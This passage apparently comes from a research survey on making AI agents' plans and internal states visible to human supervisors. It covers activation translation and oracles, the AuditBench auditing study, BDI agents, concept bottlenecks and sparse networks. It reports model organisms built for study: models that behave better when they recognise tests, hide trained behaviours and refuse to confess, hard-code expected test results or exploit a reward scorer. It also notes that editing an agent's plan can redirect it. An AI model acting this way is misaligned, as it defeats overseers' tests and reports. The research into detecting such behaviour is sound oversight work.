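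Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief probably did. They computed a pattern of activations by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that did not. Adding this pattern raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that the translations track suspicion of a test, but a measured rate of 20% does not mean the model thought there was a 20% chance it was being tested.

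The method is slow for live supervision. Each translation is about 500 tokens long, so translating every token of a 2,000-token chain of thought would produce a million tokens, which would take one copy of the verbaliser almost three hours at 100 tokens a second. A developer could run many copies or translate only a sample of tokens, but a sample can miss relevant passages. On the blackmail test, the translations showed suspicion less often than the model wrote it openly, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

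### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The user has to think of a question but does not need to train a new classifier for each property. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They start with a copy of the model under study and train a small set of additional weights. The activations go into the oracle's prompt at reserved positions, followed by a question in plain language.

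*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the standard training as having three parts. In the first, the oracle answers questions about conversations whose properties the researchers know, for example because the model had been instructed what to talk about. In the second, it does yes-or-no classification tasks. In the third, it predicts the text that came before or after the activations, which needs no human labels. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. For a model with 8 billion weights, training took ten hours on a single advanced AI chip. They then used the oracles on modified versions of the same models without retraining.

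*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer method that takes activations from every layer and devotes 5% of the training to predicting the next step in a model's chain of thought. This task is closer to what a supervisor needs, and researchers can get the labels just by letting the model continue.

An oracle may answer correctly only because it has reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and inferred the answer from that, as any reader of the text could. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. To reduce the effect of option order, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asks again with the options reversed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings moved scores by about 10%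 in either direction. They give more weight to an oracle's unprompted mention of Russian than to a "yes" when asked about Russian.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. It also finds that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that an oracle may be unable to report a concept that is present in the activations, so a "no" is only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

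### An auditor that did best from the outside

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools help someone find a problem, which is a separate question from whether their output is accurate. The study used 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each version to have its behaviour, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then trained it not to confess, using one of two methods. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 versions.

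The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
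| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Putting the first words of the target's answer in its mouth, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adding an "honesty" pattern to the target's activations | 22.3% |

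Tools that used the target's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered success by between three and four percentage points. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the auditor succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and one with chat alone, but the best tools that only queried the model succeeded in 15.

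Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for why a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. First, agents often use tools badly. One tool let the auditor have the target continue raw text without a helper, but the auditor never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Second, some tools produce false leads, as when the "honesty" pattern made models admit to faults they did not have. Third, the auditor does not always form the right hypothesis from the evidence. For example, one model cheated by writing the expected test results directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder found patterns related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general coding questions.

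The design may also have favoured the outside tools. The helper models wrote new prompts in response to the auditor's hints, while the oracles and sparse autoencoders read activations from 50 generic prompts. A habit of flattering Anthropic researchers may leave little trace when nobody in the prompt works at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the auditor find this habit. Having the target write the user's messages worked almost every time on two of the models with the habit, because the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

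Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a natural language autoencoder, a tool *AuditBench* did not cover, by giving it to an auditing agent investigating a model that exploited known errors in the system that scored its answers. The agent could translate activations from conversations it chose, and it sometimes traced the model's odd behaviour to its cause without access to the training data. The translations helped it connect habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, with that cause, but did not significantly increase the number of habits it found. The translations also varied by layer, and those from a later layer mentioned specific habits but not their common cause.

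An auditor can try hundreds of prompts before deployment, but a supervisor needs to know what the agent is doing now. Questioning a copy of the model may reveal what it tends to do, but not whether it is doing so in this run. The *AuditBench* result therefore supports testing models from the outside before release more strongly than it supports leaving their internals off a live display.

### Moving away from complete reverse-engineering

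Many researchers had hoped to go much further and reconstruct, part by part, the algorithm a network learned. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team had stopped pursuing this. They were disappointed by the progress they and others had made, and thought nearly complete reverse-engineering was still a long way off.

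Several obstacles make a network's internals hard to interpret. Networks seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and sparse autoencoders separate these only approximately, with an error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate. Agents are harder still to interpret because their behaviour also depends on randomly chosen words and on what their tools return over many turns.

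Nanda and colleagues now choose practical problems and try the simplest methods first. Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appeared to misbehave in 0% of Anthropic's tests because it often recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern representing that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. This method did at least as well as sparse autoencoders and didn't require knowing how the rest of the network worked.

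Some commenters on the Alignment Forum objected, one arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. A longtime sceptic of this kind of research replied that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. Nanda and colleagues do not rule out the larger goal succeeding with more time and investment, and describe it as one bet among several.

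A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, toward work likely to improve safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which Lindsey says makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models have misbehaved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that readers should be sceptical of individual factual claims in translated activations, and suggest using the translations to form hypotheses, then testing these with other methods.

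*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that Goodfire published in October 2026, makes the most optimistic recent case for full reverse-engineering. Cammarata argues that much of the field misread the evidence when it concluded that single neurons (the units of a network) were hopeless to interpret. That conclusion rested partly on examples such as a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata now thinks most neurons can be understood even in very large language models, but presents this as a working hypothesis.

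If that is right, designers would gain something like the autopilot's named variables. They would still lack its short list of modes and the rules for switching between them, which depend on how the neurons work together. Natural language autoencoders do not supply those rules either, because they describe what an activation encodes at one point, not the algorithm that produced it.

A crew can learn an autopilot's modes from a manual, but a complete and exact description of a network with billions of weights could be too long for anyone to learn, so it might not give a supervisor the understanding a pilot has. Someone would have to shorten it by deciding which internal differences matter for the task, as Degani and Heymann did for machines with known modes. A designer building a display in the next few years should not count on this, although the two teams' decisions don't show that it is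 impossible.

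## Explicit goals and plans around learned components

A designer who can't read a plan from a network can store one outside it, in ordinary software, and use learned components only for work that nobody knows how to program. A display can then show the stored plan directly. BDI agents, an early version of this idea based on a theory about people, store beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data.

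The philosopher Michael Bratman studied what plans do for people who have limited time to think. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, lists some of the requirements on plans. Once someone adopts a plan, it governs their later behaviour, and they need a special reason to give it up. The plan is usually sketchy at first, and they fill in smaller plans when the time comes. Their plans also have to fit together and make sense given what they believe. For example, someone who has decided to take the 9:40 train stops comparing trains with buses, leaves the route to the station until morning, and doesn't book a dentist's appointment for ten. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlines a computer agent whose plans limit its further reasoning in this way.

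This commitment also helps an observer predict what the agent will do. If the agent reconsidered everything at every moment, its current plan would be a poor guide to its actions ten minutes later.

### The program

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a practical program. Its beliefs are simple facts about the present, such as "the lift is working". Its desires are the goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to and not yet finished. Programmers also write a plan library in advance. Each plan in it has a triggering event, a condition that must hold, and a body made up of actions and subgoals. The program then repeats a cycle:

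1. Find the plans that match new events and current beliefs.
2. Choose among them and add the chosen ones to the intentions.
3. Carry out the next action of an intention.
4. Collect new events from outside.
5. Drop goals and intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

The programmer also decides how firmly the agent keeps its intentions. In OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, one agent worked out the landing order for aircraft. It kept to that order until all the aircraft had landed or it believed the next one could not meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it work out a new order. Someone who knew this rule could tell what the order was and what would change it.

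Rao and Georgeff note that a program can fit this description without storing the three attitudes separately. They store them separately partly because this helps when the system must communicate with people. Rao (1996) adds, more practically, that working systems use data structures because reasoning with the full logical theories was too complex.

### Printing a delivery robot's intention

Suppose a hospital robot has three plans:

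| Trigger | Condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Request to deliver a parcel | Parcel on board | Reach the right floor, go to the room, hand over the parcel |
| Need to reach another floor | Lift working | Go to the lift, call it, ride to the floor |
| Need to reach another floor | Lift out of order | Go to the front desk, ask a porter for help |

When someone asks the robot to take parcel 7 to room 312, it adopts the first plan. That plan's first step is a subgoal, so the robot adopts the second plan to achieve it. Its intention is now a stack: deliver parcel 7 to room 312, reach the third floor, go to the lift.

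A display only has to print this stack. The program takes the robot's next action from the same data, so the printed intention, unlike a chain of thought, can't diverge from the decision. A supervisor who knows the library can also predict that the robot will go to the front desk if the lift breaks down. Like the autopilot's designers, the robot's designer has a finite list of named plans, written rules for moving between them, and stored variables such as the room number.

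Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found that one BDI language still didn't show whether an intention had succeeded or failed, which people need to know. The program deleted the intention in either case once it could go no further. Archibald and colleagues gave each outside request an identifier and one of four statuses: pending, active, success or failure.

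They also estimate the agent's progress. Before the agent runs, their program lists every sequence of steps it could take, counting the event and the choice of plan as steps. In their example, one plan has two actions and another has three, so the full sequences have four and five steps. After the first plan's first action, progress is 3/4. If that action fails and the agent switches to the other plan, progress drops to 2/5.

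Separate rules direct a person's attention by creating new tasks when the agent forms a belief. In one example, a drone with a faulty engine lands and parks itself, and the belief that it has parked creates a task to send its location to a human teammate. The drone model had only 44 states, so software could check all of them. This check confirmed, for instance, that a completed intention always leads to the status "success".

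Archibald and colleagues describe the framework as an initial one. Actions take different lengths of time, so a task with 75% of its steps done may still have most of its time left. They had not tested the accuracy of the progress estimates, and they left the question of what people most need to see for later work. They also note that a person may sometimes care more about why an agent is doing something than about how far it has got.

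### Where the learned parts go

A real hospital robot also has to recognise doors, understand requests and pick up unfamiliar objects, and learned components are good at these tasks. Each component makes part of the system opaque, and which part depends on where the component is used.

| Learned component | What a display can show faithfully | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Perception that supplies beliefs | The belief the planner is using | Why the network reported it |
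| Language model that translates a request | The formal goal and the plan for it | Why the model chose that goal |
| Language model that proposes plans | The plan and the checks it passed | Why the model proposed this plan |
| Skill that a plan calls | Which skill is running, and its target | How the network carries it out |
| Language-model agent with a written plan | The text of the plan | Whether the plan governs the agent |

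When an agent's perception is learned, its display can accurately show the information the planner is using even if that information is wrong. If a network misclassifies a closed glass door as an open doorway, the display will show "door open" because that is the planner's input. A supervisor who can see the door then has a chance to stop the robot before it drives into the glass, but the display won't explain why the network made the mistake.

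In LLM+P, a language model translates a request into a formal planning problem by listing the objects, the starting facts and the goal. A human expert has already described what each action requires and changes. An ordinary planning program then searches for a plan. Suppose a manager asks a robot to clear a corridor before an inspection, and the model writes the goal as "nothing in the corridor". The plan will remove everything, including the emergency trolley. A supervisor could spot this mistake in the goal before the robot moved anything, although a mistake among hundreds of starting facts would be harder to find.

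In LLM-Modulo systems, a language model instead proposes a plan, and an exact checker accepts or rejects it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) measured how often models fail without such a checker. The study gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions 50 planning tasks in plain language, such as moving hospital patients between beds. Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action that was impossible at that point. The systems recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts at such tasks. These models are now old and were not trained for long reasoning, so current models may do much better.

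A checker would catch every impossible action if its model of the task were correct. If that model omitted a patient's need for isolation, the checker would accept a plan that put the patient on an open ward. It also can't show why the language model produced one valid plan rather than another.

Some developers put language models inside BDI agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes two designs that leave different things opaque. ChatBDI combines a language model with an existing BDI framework so that people can talk to the agents. In NatBDI, people write plans in ordinary language, and a learned model judges whether each plan's condition follows from the agent's current beliefs. A display could still show the plan NatBDI chose, but a supervisor could no longer look up the rule for choosing it. *astra-langchain4j* (2026), which adds calls to language models to a traditional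 BDI toolkit, reports that there has been little work of this kind.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting the language model suggest beliefs and draft plans, but having the surrounding program adopt, monitor and revise them by explicit rules. One such rule might require a person's approval before a goal becomes an intention. The supervisor then knows which plan is in force and what would make the agent drop it, even though how the model produced the plan remains opaque.

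The same division is harder to keep when a network carries out the plan. *Do What You Say* (2025) studied robot policies that write a textual plan and then generate movements. The plans were often correct, and most failures came from movements that did not follow them. A display reading "picking up the cup" could therefore report the plan accurately while the hand closed on something else.

### Editing the plan to see what happens

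A plan might have no influence on the network that is supposed to follow it. Researchers can test this as they would test a signal in the activations, by changing the plan, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the behaviour changes to match. If they replace room 312 with room 305 in the BDI robot's stack, the robot will go to room 305. A learned component may carry on as before, in which case the plan does not influence it.

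Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, found this in a robot system they had built for the purpose. A large network planned a series of target positions for the arm, and a smaller one turned each target into movements. They replaced every target with the arm's position at the start of that segment, so that the plan in effect told the arm to stay where it was. They then measured

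U = success rate with the plan − success rate with the targets erased

On a set of long simulated tasks, U was zero. The smaller network also received the planner's representation of the camera images and the instruction, and nothing in its training forced it to use the targets as well.

A decorative plan can still predict behavior well. The targets and the movements came from the same images, so displaying the targets might usually have shown where the arm was going. But a supervisor could not have redirected the arm by changing a target. The predictions could also fail if the two networks interpreted an unusual scene differently.

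Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of the smaller network and changed the training to discourage shortcuts. Erasing the targets now reduced success by 7.4 percentage points, so the plan now had some effect. But the robot still completed most tasks without usable targets, which means it was relying heavily on other information.

Replacing a plan with a different one is a stronger test than erasing it. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* on DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes its reasoning before each short series of movements. They changed the objects named in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". The table shows how often the robot completed the original task.

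| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the success lost to the wrong instruction, so the reasoning text clearly influences what the robot does. Trinh and colleagues had expected correct reasoning to bring success within 5 to 15 points of normal, but success remained 38 points below normal. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the policy directly, or its conflict with the reasoning may have disrupted the policy.

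The result also depends on the task and the model. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene or a shared goal already determined more of what to do, wrong reasoning lowered performance by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. Trinh and colleagues cite tests of another policy, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction named different tasks. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never the one in the instruction. A developer therefore has to run the test on the model and the kind of task that the supervisor will see.

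In driving, the equivalent test is to overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right" in the car's reasoning and see whether the planned path turns right. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of intervention generally impractical to train on directly. They instead trained a critic to score whether the description of the scene, the reason for the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path agree with one another. These should agree if the reasoning controls the car, but agreement doesn't prove that it does, because a network could compute the path separately and generate reasons to match.

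Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo, a driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse, which is a reason for concern about ordinary training. Using the critic's score as a reward made the reasoning 18% more faithful by their measure than training on path error alone, while driving performance remained competitive.

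### Plans that language-model agents write down

Many language-model agents keep a plan or a to-do list in a file. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, see this as part of a wider shift of memory and procedures out of the model and into lasting structures that people can inspect. The file is easy to display, but the model reads it as text and may not follow it.

Liu and colleagues, who found that reminding coding agents of their plan could reduce violations, also edited the plan in several ways. The standard plan told agents to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and validate the fix. When the researchers removed the reproduction step, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still often performed it, though less consistently than when they had no plan. When the researchers moved that step after the fix, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight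 from finding the code to fixing it, as the new plan required, but Devstral-small kept to the old order. The plan therefore had some influence, but so did ways of working that the models had learned in training. The developers wrote these plans, and an agent might follow a plan of its own more closely.

A plan's influence may also fade during a run. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B write a plan for household tasks in a text game. They replayed each run with the planning request and the model's reply removed, then compared the activations before each action with those from the original run. The average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, where zero means that the two sets of activations point in the same direction.

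This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan, because its later messages could repeat parts of the plan in both versions. The pattern also didn't hold in a Qwen3 model, where the difference grew over time. In a separate test, Mehta and Datta deleted most of the agent's history to save space, and the agent's success rate fell from 56.7% to 22.0%. When they kept the plan and deleted the rest, the rate was 20.7%. The agent evidently needed other parts of the history, such as what it had seen and done, so a display of only the plan would omit much of what its success depended on.

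Text written just before an action can have a much stronger effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes interrupting a model's reasoning to add a sentence saying that a different move was correct. If the model had put less than 70% probability on the move it would eventually make, its preferred move always switched to the suggested one. Even at 95% or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A supervisor who wants to redirect an agent may therefore do better to add a correction at the current step than to edit an earlier plan.

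A designer can also have the surrounding program enforce part of the plan. The program can store the plan as data and give the model only the tools that the current step allows. If the step is "find the bug", for example, the model can read files but can't change them. Moving or deleting a step then changes what the agent can do, regardless of how the model interprets the text. The model's choices within each step remain as opaque as before.

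### What an explicit plan costs

A binding plan can stop an agent from doing something sensible that the plan's author did not foresee. Liu and colleagues found that without the standard plan, all four models solved fewer problems overall, but each solved 11 to 34 problems that it had failed to solve with the plan. Repeated runs suggested that chance explained many of these, leaving 4 to 16 per model. In those cases, the plan had required the model to reproduce the bug first, and the model wrote a faulty test and then kept trying to make it pass. The models did worse with an incomplete plan than with no plan.

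Agents often depart from their plans, and not always for the worse. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports that 78% of ordinary runs drifted off course on one set of coding problems, and 86% on a harder set. When a second program advised the agent during the run, some successful runs still departed from the plan, and the departures apparently helped. A supervisor needs to see these departures, but stopping all of them would lose some good solutions.

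Planning also takes time. In Xie and colleagues' first system, a real two-armed robot took 1,094 milliseconds to produce a plan and spent 71% of its running time waiting. Producing each target in one pass instead of number by number cut planning time to 125 milliseconds. Making the system's actions depend on its plan did not reduce task success in this case. The final system succeeded in 98.45% of simulated tasks, compared with a reported 96.85% for the model it was based on, which did not use these targets. On the real robot, the versions they compared had similar success rates.

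Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found a larger advantage for planning in advance. The best system that wrote a whole plan before acting solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks, while the best agent that chose its actions as it went solved 40%. The environment doesn't explain this gap, because agents of the second kind could have looked up the task, written the same plan and carried it out. They checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. But the tests suited planning in advance, since a single impossible action ended the attempt and nothing changed unexpectedly. The advantage would probably be smaller in a busy hospital.

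Exact planners and checkers also need someone to write down what every action requires and changes. That is feasible for moving parcels between floors, but nobody has such a description for most office work. A library of hand-written plans covers only the situations its programmers thought of. A language model can propose plans for tasks that neither covers, but no exact checker can verify those plans.

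The main reply to these objections is that a supervisor can change an explicit plan. In an experiment that Trinh and colleagues cite, people's corrections to a robot's written reasoning raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Rao and Georgeff report that replacing conventional rules with BDI plans in an air-combat simulation cut the time to change tactics from two months to less than a day. Changing a plan requires no retraining and, unlike the edits to the Sokoban network, no knowledge of what the activations mean. User studies still have to establish whether people notice the wrong step in time.

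Anyone else who can write to the plan can redirect the agent. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, changing the objects in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points even though the instruction was correct. They point out that common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to confirm a command, don't examine the reasoning. If a supervisor can edit the plan, the designer also has to restrict who else can edit it and show the supervisor when it has changed.

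## Networks built or trained to be easier to read

Storing a plan in ordinary software leaves the learned components around it as opaque as before. Some researchers therefore try to make the network itself easier to read, either by choosing its structure before training or by rewarding readability during training. These methods can reduce accuracy or require more computing power or time.

### Deciding from named concepts

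A concept bottleneck model is a network in two parts. The first part turns the input into scores for a fixed list of named concepts, and the second makes its decision from those scores alone. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the first part reads an X-ray and scores concepts such as "bone spurs", and the second estimates how severe the patient's arthritis is. If x is the input, g the first part and f the second, the output is

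ŷ = f(g(x))

Training a concept bottleneck model requires examples labelled with the concepts, and it penalises both wrong concepts and wrong decisions. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that concept's score, and the model then uses the corrected score to decide again. In the 2020 experiments, these models made about as many errors as ordinary networks. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents with concept bottlenecks that include relations between objects. The concepts helped them find and fix a previously unknown misalignment in the video game Pong.

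The scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a hospital robot's network scores "door open" at 0.99 when the doorway is empty and 0.91 when someone is standing in it. A display would correctly show "door open" both times. But the second part of the network could use the difference to decide whether to drive on, and the supervisor would not know that the person had affected the decision.

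*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage using data whose true concepts carry no information about the answer. A model that passed on its exact scores still classified the examples accurately. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should have. But rounding does not fully solve the problem. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about simple images. Ten such concepts can form 1,024 patterns.

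In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that concept scores can contain information beyond their concepts because of the training objective. The objective requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing more. They add a penalty for any information in a score that can't be predicted from the concept's label.

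Removing all leakage makes a model less accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales, and so can't do the task well without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that people can rarely list every relevant concept in advance, and that leakage is acceptable if the model remains accurate and still responds properly to corrections. The proposed training therefore rewards the model for making good decisions after someone has corrected every concept.

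A supervisor is more likely to correct one or two mistakes than all of them, and a partial correction can make the agent's behavior worse. Suppose a robot drives slowly if the floor is wet or its load is fragile. It mistakes a wet floor for a dry one and a sturdy load for a fragile one, so it drives slowly, which happens to be right. If the supervisor corrects only the mistake about the load, the robot speeds up on the wet floor.

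Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured this on photographs of 200 bird species. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the average result. But in 91.2% of the correction orders they tried, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that make the answer worse reduced this to 51.4% and cut the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The remaining harm was small on average, but a supervisor still could not assume that every accurate correction would help.

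### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of the paddle, that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes VIPER, a method for training a tree to copy a network's policy. The network first plays a game, and VIPER trains a tree on its choices. The tree then plays and reaches new situations, and VIPER adds the network's choices in those situations to the training data. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

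The tree should be most accurate where mistakes are expensive, so VIPER picks training examples in proportion to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the value of the network's own choice. If that choice has the highest value, this is the importance measure that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick video clips. For the delivery robot in that example, the edge of the stairwell would count 50 times as much as the empty hall.

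| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated robot run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Software can check a tree much more easily than a network. The tree for simplified Pong had played perfectly in tests, but a formal check showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added one condition at the top of the tree, and a second check proved that the new tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. The original network did not have this flaw, but they had no way of knowing whether it had others.

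A display of the tree is faithful if the tree controls the agent. If the network stays in control and the tree only explains its choices, the tree may differ from the network, as it did near the edge of the screen.

The tree is limited partly by the input it needs. The Atari Pong tree used seven numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, that another program had extracted from the image. A robot that relies on a camera would still need an opaque network to extract such numbers, and nobody has a comparable short list for the text that a language-model agent reads.

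Large trees are also hard to understand. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves. A person could follow any one decision in at most 16 tests, but could hardly learn the whole tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to VIPER, arguing that people can always work out which rules led to an action but can't carry out a deep tree's calculations themselves.

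### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of a network's connections during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron could then use only a few inputs, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

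The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed target, and called what remained a circuit. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

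The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This successful prediction is good evidence that they had understood the circuit. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

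*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones, which is not the case in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights is both more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even a small modern language model has billions. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

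Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translations between their activations, and limiting the sparse model to an important subject such as deception. In early tests, they changed the "quotation mark" signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark.

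### Signals that training erases

An ordinary network's structure can also affect what a probe reads from it, even if nobody chose the structure for that purpose. Carmichael used linear probes on single layers to detect tokens that a model predicts badly. On average, the model's confidence (the probability it gives its most likely next token) accounted for about 60% of the probes' apparent signal, and what remained varied widely between models. Carmichael defines observability as how well a probe predicts the model's loss beyond what confidence and the overall size of the model's activations explain.

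To calculate it, Carmichael ranks the tokens by probe score and by loss. The next step removes from each ranking whatever the rankings by confidence and activation size can predict. The correlation between the two remainders is the observability:

ρ = corr(probe score after controls, loss after controls)

A stricter version also removes whatever a small network can predict about the loss from the model's final layer. If the probe can still predict some of what remains, it is using information that the small network did not get from the final layer.

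The clearest comparison uses Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with similar methods. The attention heads in the table are the parts of each layer that fetch information from earlier tokens.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads | Observability | After the stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
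| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

Carmichael treats a signal that scores 0.15 or less as too weak to detect reliably. A second version of the 1.4B model, trained on deduplicated data, scored 0.100. All the Pythia models with other shapes scored between 0.21 and 0.38. Using more complex probes or looking in other layers did not recover the missing signal.

The 1.4B model had the signal early in training, when its observability reached 0.314. In both the 1B and the 1.4B model, the signal fell below the detectable level about a ninth of the way through training. By the end of training, it had recovered in the 1B model but not in the 1.4B model. Both models kept getting better at predicting text, and the 1.4B model finished as the better predictor, so a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed that the signal was lost.

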